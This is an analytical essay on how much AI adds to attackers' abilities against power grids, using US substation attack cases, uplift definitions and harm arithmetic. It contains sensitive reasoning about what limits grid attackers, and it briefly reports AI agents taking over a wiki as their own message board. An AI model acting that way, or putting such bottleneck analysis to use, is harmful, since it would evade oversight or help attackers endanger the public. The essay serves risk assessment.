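# What low-tech attacks on power grids show about how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities

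## The argument that AI adds little, and the terms it needs

Burglars, lone activists, small political groups and hackers who work for states have all attacked power grids, most of them without help from artificial intelligence. AI systems can now answer technical questions, write software and carry out long tasks, so governments and AI companies want to know how much these systems add to what an attacker could already do. Researchers call that addition *uplift*. Power grids are a good place to look for it because the public record shows what attackers managed without AI.

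Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026), an article on a technology news site, compares two stories from the same few days. In one, OpenAI's AI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board for themselves. In the other, saboteurs knocked large generating units in Germany offline, although the wider electricity supply stayed stable. The article concludes that low-tech threats can do much more real damage than rogue software, "at least for now".

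If people with few skills can already carry out low-tech attacks on power grids (physical attacks made with ordinary means and no specialist organisation), AI may add very little, because there is not much left to teach. But far more people could attempt such attacks than ever do. Anything that persuaded more of them to try, or made it easier to try, could matter a lot even if it taught them nothing. The ease of the attacks supports both arguments, so choosing between them requires a fairly precise definition of "adds".

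### How a grid works, and why losing one part rarely causes a blackout

A grid carries electricity from power stations to the people who use it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts* divides this process into three steps. Transmission lines carry electricity over long distances at high voltage, because less of it is lost in the wires that way. They usually lead to a substation, where operators switch electricity or change its voltage. Distribution lines then carry it the last, shorter distance at the voltages customers need, about 120 volts for a typical American home.

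Grid operators usually have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it. When demand exceeds what the stations that run all day can supply, operators increase output from stations that are on standby or running below their limit, import electricity from farther away, or call on customers who agreed in advance to use less. Utilities began connecting their transmission systems in the second half of the twentieth century, so a region short of power can often draw on its neighbours.

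Planners build in spare capacity as well. Germany's grid development plan, the Netzentwicklungsplan, sets out the usual rule, called n-1. If one component fails while the grid is carrying its maximum forecast load, supply must continue and the failure must not spread. The remaining components therefore need enough spare capacity to take over the load. For some sensitive areas, planners also require the grid to survive a second failure while one component is already out of service. In local distribution, however, they accept some interruptions if crews can fix them within a set time. *Safety is the top priority*, from Swissgrid, the operator of the Swiss transmission network, gives the same redundancy as the reason single elements can fail without endangering the whole system.

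Damage to a grid is different from loss of power to its customers. A common measure of the loss is customer-hours, the number of customers cut off multiplied by the hours each was without power. If 3,000 homes go dark for four hours, the loss is 12,000 customer-hours. If an attacker wrecks an expensive piece of equipment and other lines pick up the load, the loss is zero, although the owner still has a repair bill. News reports tend to call both attacks successful. It is clearer to say that an attack succeeds when the attacker does the intended damage, and to report the harm as a separate number, which may be tiny.

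### What uplift is, and what it is not

The idea behind uplift is a comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about AI models that anyone can download, proposed a framework based on *marginal* risk, the additional risk that society faces because of the models, relative to existing technologies. It recommended working out the existing risk and defences before asking whether a model makes anything worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who do a task with an AI system and people who do it under a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI.

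For attacks on grids, *marginal uplift* is the harm an attacker can do with AI minus the harm the same attacker could do with the best help available without it. The *baseline* is that other help, which includes search engines, books, forums and accomplices. A chatbot that explains what a substation is gives no uplift, because the Environmental Protection Agency explains it on a public page. A chatbot that does the work of an accomplice might give a lot, even if it knows less than the accomplice would, because an accomplice can reveal the plan to others.

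Writers use "uplift" in different senses, so readers should check which one an author means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's AI institute applies the word to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses it, and when it does it means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Company safety policies also rarely quantify uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools without saying how much uplift is material.

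It is also hard to establish a baseline without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now include AI, so a control group limited to the internet still gets some AI help. Participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home. Both problems improve the control group's results and make the uplift look smaller. New experiments have no clean way to avoid this, which is one reason to study grid attacks from before chatbots existed.

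Uplift is often confused with a model's raw ability. Benchmarks measure raw ability by scoring a model's answers to fixed questions, while an uplift trial compares the performance of people who have access to the model with that of people who don't. A model can score very well on a benchmark and still give an attacker nothing, either because the answers are in any library or because the attacker can't act on them. A mediocre model can also add a lot for someone who had no other help.

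The other is whether the model will answer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who make them, and these safeguards reduce the help an attacker gets. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates the two by asking how likely the same hypothetical attacker is to succeed with no AI assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the assistant as the company would release it. The difference between the first two likelihoods is the uplift the model could give, and the safeguards determine how much of it remains. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the model would add if it answered. An alarming answer is also weak evidence of uplift until somebody has checked what a search engine would have turned up.

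### A formula for expected harm

Definitions alone do not say where AI would have to help in order to matter. For that it is useful to write the expected harm of a year's attacks as a product:

**expected yearly harm = people willing × attempts per person × chance that nobody stops the attempt beforehand × chance of success × harm per success**

Published risk models have much the same structure, including those in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The five-factor version has the advantage of separating attempts stopped by police, guards or informants from attempts that simply fail.

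These factors depend on the attacker's knowledge, coordination and motivation. *Knowledge* is the information and practical skill that an attack requires. *Coordination* is finding, trusting and directing other people without being discovered. *Motivation* is the willingness to carry out an attack and accept its risks. Each mainly affects some of the factors, and some factors can rise further than others.

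| Factor | What mainly affects it | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| People willing | Motivation | No fixed ceiling |
| Attempts per person | Motivation | No fixed ceiling |
| Chance that nobody stops the attempt | Coordination | 1 ÷ the present chance |
| Chance of success | Knowledge, coordination | 1 ÷ the present chance |
| Harm per success | Knowledge, coordination | No fixed ceiling |

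Help with carrying out attacks can multiply harm only so far, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If 40% of the attempts that go ahead now succeed, an assistant that made every attempt succeed would multiply harm by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, assuming it changed nothing else. If 80% now succeed, the same assistant would multiply harm by only 1.25. The strongest arithmetical argument that AI adds little is that the easier an attack already is, the less an attacker can gain from help with carrying it out.

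The same arithmetic gives a much higher ceiling when attacks are hard. If only 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, AI could raise the success rate at most a hundredfold. The actual increase might be far smaller, but the formula doesn't rule out one that large. The bound is therefore informative for attacks that beginners already manage, but close to useless for attacks at which nearly everyone fails.

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose ten people are willing to attack a grid, and each makes one attempt a year. The authorities stop half of the attempts beforehand, and 40% of the remaining five succeed. If each of the two successful attacks causes 100,000 customer-hours of lost power, the expected harm is 200,000 customer-hours a year.

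Now suppose the same ten people get an AI system. Their success rate rises from 40% to 50%, a factor of 1.25. Each makes two attempts a year instead of one because preparation is quicker, a factor of 2. But they are also hastier and leave more traces, so the authorities stop 70% of attempts, up from 50%. The share that gets through therefore falls from 50% to 30%, a factor of 0.6. Multiplying the three factors gives 1.5. Of the twenty attempts a year, six go ahead and three succeed, and the yearly harm is 300,000 customer-hours.

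A test of the success rate alone would have shown an increase of a quarter, but harm rose by half. Most of the difference comes from a *volume effect*, a change in how many attacks people attempt as distinct from how often they succeed. The result is also quite sensitive to how many attempts the police stop. If they had stopped 80%, the three factors would have multiplied to exactly 1 and the AI system would have added no harm, even though each attacker was better informed and made twice as many attempts.

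The average success rate can also fall while AI increases harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI leaves the ten original attackers unchanged and draws in ten beginners, who make one attempt each. The authorities still stop half of all attempts, and the beginners succeed in 20% of the rest, half the original rate. They add one success to the original two, so harm again rises by half, but the average success rate falls from 40% to 30%. A rise in clumsy, failed attacks is therefore compatible with AI making things worse.

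Because the five factors are multiplied, a 10% increase in any one of them raises harm by 10%. The everyday meaning of *bottleneck*, the narrowest point of a pipe, does not fit the formula, because it suggests that widening any other part does nothing. It is more useful to define the bottleneck as the factor whose loosening would raise expected harm most, which depends on how far each factor could realistically move. There need not be a single bottleneck. In the nine cyberattack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, none of their four factors played the key role in the increase.

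### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case for thinking that AI adds little can be written out fairly exactly. It gathers points that different writers tend to make separately:

1. The attacks on record took little specialist knowledge.
2. So a lack of knowledge is not what limits such attacks.
3. What limits them is willingness, and the ability to organise undetected.
4. AI mainly supplies knowledge.
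5. Small physical attacks are a fair guide to large ones and to cyberattacks.

The conclusion is that AI's marginal uplift for attacks on power grids is small.

The argument is decent. If low-tech attacks are easy yet rare, something other than know-how must be scarce. The likely candidates are people who want to attack a grid and people who can work together without being exposed by an informant or a careless message. A better reference book would then add little, because hardly anyone wants to use it. The ceiling on the success rate also supports this conclusion.

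The weakest step is probably the one from premise 1 to premise 2. A record of attacks leaves out anyone who wanted to attack, could not work out how, and gave up. If ninety out of a hundred willing people dropped out for that reason (an invented figure, since nobody has a real one), lack of knowledge would have prevented nine-tenths of the attempts. But the record would show only ten attacks, all by people who needed no specialist knowledge, and an observer would conclude that knowledge was no obstacle. When knowledge works in this way, it affects the number of attempts, for which the formula has no fixed ceiling, so the limit of 2.5 does not apply. The record can therefore support premise 2 only with some sign of how many people tried to learn and failed, or of what the attackers themselves found difficult.

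Premise 4 is about AI, so no history of attacks made without AI can establish it. It was more plausible when chatbots mostly answered questions. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four widely used AI platforms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the information they gave "wasn't new" but that they assembled it within hours, where the work would otherwise take weeks or months. Judged by content alone, that is no uplift. But people abandon projects that take too much work, and they risk discovery during weeks of preparation. Saving time can therefore increase both the number of attempts per person and the chance of getting through, and premise 4 leaves out both factors. Whether this makes much practical difference depends on whether preparation time ever deterred attackers.

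AI might also reduce the need for coordination. Kempkey and colleagues argue that it offers both the adaptability of a human adviser and the secrecy of working alone, and they expect this to increase the number of capable attackers. If so, the conclusion could be wrong even if premise 3 is correct, because AI would loosen the constraint that premise 3 identifies.

Premise 5 broadens the conclusion the most and has the least support. It extends the argument from small physical attacks to attacks that would take many people, rare technical skill, or both. Few attempts at these attacks succeed, so AI could raise the success rate by a large amount. Someone who accepts the first four premises for low-tech attacks can reject the fifth without contradiction, but would then have to judge each kind of attack on its own evidence.

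The conclusion also needs a unit, because "small" could mean a small multiple or a small number of customer-hours. A small multiple can still add many customer-hours if the attack is large. A 25% increase in the harm from minor attacks is hard to notice, but the same increase in the expected harm from a week-long national blackout would be serious, even if such a blackout is very unlikely.

### Who thinks AI adds little, and who thinks it adds a lot

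Researchers on terrorism have made much of the sceptical case. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, looks at propaganda, recruitment, reconnaissance and planning. It says that chatbots make some of this work more efficient and easier to scale, but finds limited evidence that they significantly increase what terrorists can do. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, had earlier put the case more bluntly. He thought that terrorists could exploit generative AI but that the threat remained theoretical without further evidence of use in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*.

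These claims depend on the evidence available when they were made, so they can become outdated. The absence of documented cases is only weak evidence that AI adds little if few people have used a capable model, but it becomes stronger once such models are widely used. The West Point article's finding is the more durable of the two because it concerns what AI changes for terrorists and does not depend on whether they use it.

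Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", are only partly in this camp. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that AI may lower some information barriers to biological attacks, but that attackers must still get materials and apply practical skill. This is close to premises 2 and 4. On cyberattacks, though, they expect a difficult transition and name power grids among the poorly defended systems that "will be at real risk". They mainly disagree about the remedy, and would rather spend money on making such systems resilient than restrict what AI companies may release.

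The opposing claim, that AI widens the circle of attackers, predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that progress in AI would let more actors carry out familiar attacks, at a higher rate and against a wider range of plausible targets. It added that AI might make some actors more willing to attack. In the formula, these are mostly volume effects, and the point about willingness directly contradicts premise 4.

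The strongest claim about infrastructure comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that only highly skilled operatives or states can currently carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on systems such as power grids, and that AI could let individuals cause disruption on a scale previously possible only for governments. This is compatible with premises 1 to 3 if those premises are read as being about low-tech attacks, but it contradicts premise 5.

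Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI, he suggests that bad actors who have a motive but lack the skill might gain the most from the technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage. Amodei was writing mainly about biology, the area that worries him most. His reasoning is harder to apply to low-tech attacks on a grid, which unskilled people could already carry out.

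Other writers expect AI to make ordinary violence more effective without transforming it. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) describes better conventional attacks as the most likely violent misuse of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes terrorists as good at adopting existing technology but rarely the first to develop it, and predicts that AI will let individuals and smaller groups do more. Broekaret and Clarke take a middle position in a Hudson Institute article about the Islamic State. They conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe and the more likely ones only moderately more severe, though they warn that small gains in efficiency can compound.

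It is hard to tell from observed cyberattacks how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. Despite its alarming headline, Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) notes that recent attacks seem to have caused only limited disruption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but could not determine whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. An increase in recorded attacks might be due to AI or to better detection.

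*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what it would take to cause $100 billion of damage. GovAI found no single technical skill that stands in the way. The main constraint appeared to be the operational capacity to coordinate many different abilities at once. The most capable states may already have that capacity, and for them the main constraint appeared to be fear of retaliation. These are the coordination and willingness of premise 3, applied to a far larger attack than a lone saboteur's. But coordination on this scale takes a large, skilled organisation, and an AI system that could do the work of one would supply much more than knowledge.

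## How much knowledge the attackers needed

Three kinds of knowledge are worth separating, because people acquire them in different ways and AI could help with them to different degrees. The sceptical argument does not distinguish between them, either in its premise that the attacks on record took little specialist knowledge or in its conclusion that a lack of knowledge is not what limits attacks.

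*Public facts* are things anyone can look up, such as what a substation does and that damage to one can leave its customers without power. *Practical skill* is the ability to do a physical job successfully and without getting hurt. People mostly get it by practising, ideally alongside someone who already has it. *Grid-level understanding* is knowing how the rest of a network will respond when one part fails, which depends on where there is spare capacity and what the operators will do in the next few minutes. Planners work this out with detailed computer models of their own network.

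Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the others. An electrician may have plenty of practical skill but no idea how a regional network would respond to a fault, while a retired planner may understand the network's response but have little practical skill.

Five American cases show roughly how much of each kind of knowledge the attackers had. Men have pleaded guilty in two of them, a suspect is awaiting trial in a third, and the two best-known cases remain unsolved. The cases with guilty pleas come first because they are the only ones where anyone can check a guess about the attackers against the attackers themselves.

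### Burglars, and a suspect in Arizona

On Christmas Day 2022, Matthew Greenwood and Jeremy Crahan damaged four substations in Pierce County, Washington, so that they could rob businesses and cash machines while the power was out. Federal prosecutors attributed the attacks to greed and put the damage at more than $235,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office press release, *First of two defendants sentenced to prison for Christmas Day 2022 attack*). The two men got away with about $100 from the till of a Thai restaurant (KUOW, *Pierce County power-grid attacker sentenced to federal prison*). Crahan's lawyer blamed the plan on methamphetamine.

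Prosecutors said one of the attacks cut off 8,000 customers and two others together cut off more than 7,500. The Columbian, a newspaper in the same state, reported a total of more than 30,000, about twice as many. The prosecutors did not give a separate number for the fourth substation, which may explain some of the gap. They also did not say how long the outages lasted, so the customer-hours are unknown.

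The cost is also uncertain. Soon after the arrests, *Substation Attacks Heighten Scrutiny for U.S. Electric Grid Risks*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, gave an estimate of at least $3 million. The court later ordered the pair to pay $235,699 in restitution, which may not cover the whole loss. One of the utilities expected full repairs to take several years.

Police used phone location data and surveillance footage to arrest both men within days, which prevented further attacks they were planning. A judge sentenced Crahan to 18 months in prison. Greenwood, who had completed drug treatment, received three years of probation, including a year of home confinement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Puyallup man who conspired to cut power for burglary scheme sentenced*.

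Prosecutors mention no electrical training or utility work in either man's past. The two apparently had public information and enough manual skill to do damage at all four sites. Nobody has said publicly where they learned what they knew. The theft failed, but a better understanding of electricity would not have changed how much money was in the till.

Zachary Rosenthal, aged 35, pleaded guilty on 3 December 2026 over a longer series of attacks in the same region. He admitted damaging an energy facility, conspiring to damage others and stealing guns from a dealer, according to OPB's *Washington man pleads guilty to string of power station attacks* (2026). Between August and December 2022, he and others attacked substations in Oregon and Washington, again to steal during the blackouts. They cut power to about 8,592 people and did about $911,000 of damage. The published accounts of the plea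 do not give the length of the outages.

Rosenthal pleaded guilty while in a state prison for vehicular assault. KIRO 7's *Former Tacoma resident pleads guilty in string of power substation attacks* (2026) gives his sentencing date as 1 April 2027. A co-defendant, Nathaniel Cheney, had pleaded guilty in 2025 to damaging one substation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Washington State Man Pleads Guilty to Damaging Energy Facility* puts the damage there at $26,000. Here too, the official accounts mention no technical background.

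This series also gives a rough success rate, which is rare. KIRO 7 reported attacks on eight substations, while OPB reported seven damaged and at least five outages. The two counts are probably consistent, because the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Tacoma resident indicted for damaging six different energy facilities* lists one of the Washington sites only as an attempt. At least five of the eight attacks caused outages, so an AI assistant that made all eight do so would have multiplied the number of outages by at most 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. Seven of the eight caused damage, so if damage counts as success, the maximum is 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.14.

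One crew is a tiny sample, and an expert might have caused larger outages rather than more of them. But the numbers fit the sceptical argument fairly well, since beginners who went ahead usually did damage. Practice did not obviously improve their success rate. Seven of the eight attacks fell within three weeks, and the last was the only one prosecutors charged as an attempt.

In the third, more recent case, an Arizona grand jury indicted a 23-year-old suspect over the bombing of a substation in Mesa on 21 June 2026 (Corrado, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the explosion did nearly $148,000 of damage. The explosion also severely burned the suspect, who called the emergency number himself, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026).

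The utility confirmed that the suspect was not an employee. News reports of the indictment do not mention a motive or any customers losing power. His trial may begin on 10 March 2027. Until then, the case is weak evidence about what he knew, though his injuries are some evidence about what he could do safely.

### Two attacks that nobody has solved

In April 2013, unknown attackers damaged the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs cost about $15 million and took about four weeks, but operators rerouted electricity and avoided a significant blackout. Police have never arrested anyone. In early 2023, WSOC-TV, a North Carolina television station, called the attack the largest of its type on an American substation. The station interviewed Jon Wellinghoff, who at the time of the attack chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the national regulator of electricity transmission. He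 spoke of the attackers' "level of sophistication".

In 2015 a Department of Homeland Security official said there was some indication that an insider was responsible for the Metcalf attack. The official did not say publicly what the indication was, and no charges followed. So the public evidence that the attackers had expertise is mostly the damage they did and their escape.

The attack in Moore County, North Carolina, on 3 December 2022 did much more harm to customers. More than 45,000 lost power at the peak, and about 35,000 still had none three days later, according to WYSU's *North Carolina power cut by shooting could come back earlier than planned* (2022). Duke Energy, the utility, expected to finish restoring power just before midnight on the fourth day after the attack. On that schedule, the outage comes to between 2 million and 4.5 million customer-hours, depending on how quickly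 the customers restored earlier got their power back.

Duke spent $4.55 million on repairs, Aysta (2023) told Congress on the company's behalf in *Questions for the Record*. The company had no estimate of the wider economic loss but planned to spend $535 million over four years on substation security across its territory. An 87-year-old woman who depended on an oxygen machine died, and the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Investigators had made no arrests four years after the attack, according to WSOC-TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026).

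Officials soon suggested that the attackers had expertise. Two days after the attack, *What we know about the attack on two North Carolina power substations* (Sullivan, 2022) quoted the county sheriff as saying that whoever did it "knew exactly what they were doing". His chief deputy said, in comments carried by Fox News, that detectives were looking at people with expertise in the grid. Brian Harrell, a former federal official responsible for protecting infrastructure, told Security Management he was certain that the attackers had inside knowledge. Later in the same article he called it likely, and said he was "guessing" that a disgruntled former contractor was responsible.

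Investigators looked for an insider. Emails obtained by WSOC-TV show that the FBI asked Duke for location records of employees who had visited either substation in the previous month, and for the records of everyone the company had dismissed in the three months before the attack. These requests were sensible, but they show only that investigators took the possibility of an insider seriously.

No public finding establishes whether the Moore County attackers were insiders. By December 2023, at least 12 search warrants, totaling more than 400 pages, had become public. Detectives had identified a person of interest within two days of the attack, according to Transformer Technology's *Power Transformers Under Fire* (2023), but they had arrested nobody, and the sheriff would not say that he had definitely cleared anyone. Two years later, he promised to publish a full summary of the case when the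 time was right, according to ABC11's *Targeted attack on Duke Energy power grids in Moore County remains unsolved* (2025).

### Inferring expertise from results

After the attacks at Metcalf and in Moore County, observers inferred from the large effects that the attackers were skilled. A large effect is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, although the inference is natural.

The phrase "knew what they were doing" can mean that the attackers acted deliberately, that they knew a few public facts, or that they had professional training. The governor of North Carolina told reporters that the attack seemed "too easy" and, in the next sentence, that people knew what they were doing. These remarks are hard to reconcile if he meant training, but they are consistent and support the sceptic if he meant that the attackers acted deliberately and knew some public facts.

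The size of an outage also depends on the network. After a storm, a utility can often reroute electricity around the damage, but Duke said it could not do so in Moore County. Knowing this in advance would have required some understanding of the grid as a whole, but the same attack would have caused the same blackout without that knowledge. The outage alone is therefore not enough to show whether the attacker had it.

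Even if experts are more likely to cause a large outage, non-experts can cause most large outages if enough non-experts try. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of every 100 attackers are experts, and that experts cause a large outage 60% of the time and non-experts 10% of the time. On average, the 5 experts would cause 3 large outages and the 95 non-experts would cause 9.5. Experts would then be responsible for only 24% of large outages (3 of 12.5), although each expert is six times as likely to cause one. The real proportions are unknown, so inferring from a large outage that the attacker was an expert could be more or less reliable than in this example.

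There is also a selection effect, because governors and sheriffs give press conferences about the incidents with unusually large effects. Security Management cites at least 108 human-related incidents at American electrical facilities in the first eight months of 2022, compared with 99 in all of 2021. Among that many incidents, a few will probably have unusually large effects by luck.

The five cases can be set side by side to see whether results track what is known about the people.

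| Case | Cost of damage | Customers who lost power | Attackers' known background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | About $15 million | Very few, if any | Unknown |
| Moore County, 2022 | $4.55 million | More than 45,000 | Unknown |
| Washington, Christmas 2022 | $235,699 in restitution | About 15,000, or over 30,000 | Two burglars, no known training |
| Oregon and Washington, 2022 | About $911,000 | About 8,592 | A group of burglars, no known training |
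| Mesa, 2026 | Nearly $148,000 | None reported | Suspect was not a utility employee |

Greater damage clearly does not mean greater loss of power. The Metcalf attack cost about three times as much to repair as the Moore County attack but caused almost no loss of supply. If Metcalf's attackers wanted a blackout, they did not foresee how operators would respond. If they only wanted to destroy equipment, they did not need to understand the grid. Either way, the repair bill is a poor guide to what they understood about the network.

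The two costliest attacks are also the two unsolved ones, which could support the expertise theory. Harrell called the Christmas attackers "careless and sloppy" compared with those in North Carolina. Careless people are easier to catch, so the attackers whose backgrounds are public may be less competent than attackers in general. This bias works in the opposite direction to the press-conference effect. However, escaping arrest takes discretion, luck and probably a small number of accomplices, rather than knowledge of electricity.

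The north-western attacks come closest to providing a check on early guesses, although those guesses were more about ideology than training. The FBI warned at the time that extremists wanted to attack the grid to bring about the collapse of society. KUOW and OPB reported in January 2023 that at least some of the attacks seemed to follow far-right instruction manuals. A federal prosecutor later told KUOW that investigators had found no evidence linking Rosenthal or his accomplices to any extremist group. Other attacks in the region remain unsolved, including one in June 2022 that cut off 7,500 customers, so the original suspicion may still be right about some of them. Early suspicion was also wrong in Germany, where it first fell on a foreign power in a case that now has a single suspect.

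On this evidence, premise 1 holds for the Christmas burglars, who cut off power to thousands of customers with no known training. It is plausible but unproven for Moore County. To match even the low estimate for the Moore County attack, the burglars would have had to keep 15,000 customers without power for more than five days, and no report suggests they did. Knowledge might therefore matter more for how much harm a successful attack does than for whether an attack succeeds. Even proof that an insider took part in Moore County would not settle whether the attack *needed* one, since experts can also carry out attacks that a beginner could manage.

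### Clumsy attempts, and whether reading would have helped

The burglars' success rate is based on people who reached a substation and, as far as public accounts show, left unhurt. By contrast, if the charges are right, the suspect in the Mesa case was motivated enough to go through with an attack and had whatever public facts he needed, but ended up in hospital in critical condition. Practical skill would have been a real constraint for him. Others may have hurt themselves while preparing, or given up because they expected to get hurt.

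This objection has some force, but the Mesa attack did do damage, so it succeeded under the definition used so far if damage was all the attacker intended. A lack of skill may have mainly affected what happened to the suspect. Rosenthal's group attacked eight times in four months, but someone with severe burns who has to call for help cannot make a second attempt, and the police know where to find him. A lack of skill can therefore reduce the number of attempts per person even when it hardly changes the success rate.

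The identified attackers, including the Mesa suspect, account for 13 separate attacks on substations. One was only an attempt, and one injured the person accused of it. So practical skill appears to limit some attackers severely and others hardly at all. The average over these 13 attacks, most of them by two groups of burglars, is a poor guide to what sort of person would attack next.

How much AI could ease this constraint depends on how much of the missing skill people can learn from words, which is probably only part of it. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, even though the researchers were professional physicists with a published design and proper equipment, working openly. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

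Utilities also assume that reading isn't enough to learn line work. They put new line workers through several years of supervised apprenticeship, and would have little reason to pay for the supervision if cheap, easily available textbooks were enough.

Text can still warn readers about a danger that is not obvious, and those who take the warning seriously may avoid an injury without any practice. It can also convince readers that a plan is beyond their ability, in which case better information reduces the number of attempts. But text is a poor way to learn to notice that something is going wrong and correct it in time, because that depends on feedback, which a supervisor can give and a manual cannot. Experiments with people are a better way than the history of sabotage to find out whether a chatbot is more like a manual or a supervisor.

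That history offers one crude test of what written instructions achieve. According to Security Management, a neo-Nazi publication with guidance on attacking substations was circulating on message boards in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Its readers were presumably more willing than most people to attack a grid, and they could get the text free. If a lack of public information had been their main obstacle, they should have attacked in noticeable numbers.

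Reported incidents rose that year, but the people who have admitted attacks in the north-west, where such readers were strongly suspected, turned out to be burglars. Some readers may be behind the unsolved cases, and others may have tried and failed to follow the instructions. The episode therefore gives premise 2 modest support for public facts but much less for practical skill, because the record leaves out readers who gave up because they lacked the skill.

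## Working alone and working with others

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that attacks are limited by how many people are willing and how well they can organise without being found out. The cases so far give some reason to doubt the second limit. Two men carried out the Christmas attacks in Washington, and prosecutors have charged one person over the explosion in Mesa. If one or two people are enough, a shortage of accomplices can't explain why other people don't attack.

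This inference resembles the sceptic's inference that knowledge is unimportant because the attacks are easy, and it has a similar weakness. People who looked for accomplices and gave up leave no attack to study. But failures to coordinate are easier to see than failures to learn, because some people who looked for accomplices found an informant and ended up in court.

Coordination has several parts, and AI affects them differently. *Recruiting* means finding people who will agree to take part, which usually involves telling some people who will refuse. *Trusting* means judging who will keep quiet, both now and after an arrest. The members then have to *divide the work* and *time it* so that each does their part at the agreed moment. They also have to *stay undiscovered* throughout, including after the attack. Someone who works alone doesn't have to recruit, trust or share the work with anyone,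 but still has to stay undiscovered.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

Suppose each person an attacker recruits has an independent 10% chance of exposing the plan, whether by talking carelessly or by going to the police. With five recruits, the chance that all of them keep the plan secret is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The 10% figure is invented to show how quickly small risks add up.

The same calculation limits how much secrecy an attacker could gain by replacing every recruit with something that never talks.

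| Recruits | Chance that the plan stays secret | Largest possible increase from replacing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 times |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 times |

A pair of burglars would gain very little. A conspiracy of fifty would gain enormously, if anything could really do the work of fifty people, and this is one reason GovAI's finding about coordination in very large attacks matters more than the small cases suggest. (A state agency that vets its hackers and shields them from arrest escapes most of this arithmetic.)

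The assumption that the five risks are independent is doubtful. If all five recruits come from one online group and the police have an informant in it, the five risks are closer to a single risk, and the chance that the plan stays secret could be nearer 90% than 59%. Recruiting can also expose a plan before anyone has joined. If an attacker has to approach three people for each one who accepts, and each of the fifteen people approached carries the same 10% risk, the chance falls to 21%.

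If each recruit's 10% risk builds up evenly over the months of preparation, halving the preparation time cuts it to about 5%. A group with five recruits then has a 77% chance of staying secret. An AI system that only saved time could therefore make a group harder to discover without replacing any of its members.

### Two plots that reached the FBI first

In February 2023, federal agents arrested Brandon Russell and Sarah Beth Clendaniel over a plot to attack substations around Baltimore. Russell had founded Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group, and had served a prison sentence. Since at least November 2022 he had been discussing attacks with an FBI informant he took for a sympathiser, and he put the informant in touch with Clendaniel.

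Clendaniel pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to 18 years in prison in September 2024. A jury convicted Russell in February 2025, and he received 20 years that August. Neither had damaged anything. Crahan, who helped cut off power to thousands of people on Christmas Day, received 18 months. The charges, motives and criminal histories were very different, but the sentences show how severely American courts can treat a conspiracy that fails at the recruiting stage.

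The Nashville case involved even fewer people. On 2 November 2024, FBI agents arrested a 24-year-old man, and prosecutors filed charges including attempting to destroy an energy facility. According to their complaint, the suspect had confided in an FBI source that summer, and undercover FBI employees later posed as his helpers. If these allegations are true, he was the only real member of the plot.

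Both plots came to light because the plotters trusted somebody new, not because a committed accomplice lost their nerve. Clendaniel and Russell did not give each other away. Both cases fit the calculation with fifteen approaches better than the one with five loyal recruits.

These two cases can't show that recruiting nearly always causes a plot to fail. Informants and undercover agents find people who look for help from strangers, so a group that never does so is less likely to appear in the court record. Rosenthal's group attacked eight substations in four months without anyone stopping it beforehand. In Berlin, an arson attack cut off about 45,000 households, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Two sabotage attacks shake Germany’s power grid* (2026). The newspaper taz reported that the police still had no decisive leads in late February on the group that claimed the attack, despite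 a large reward.

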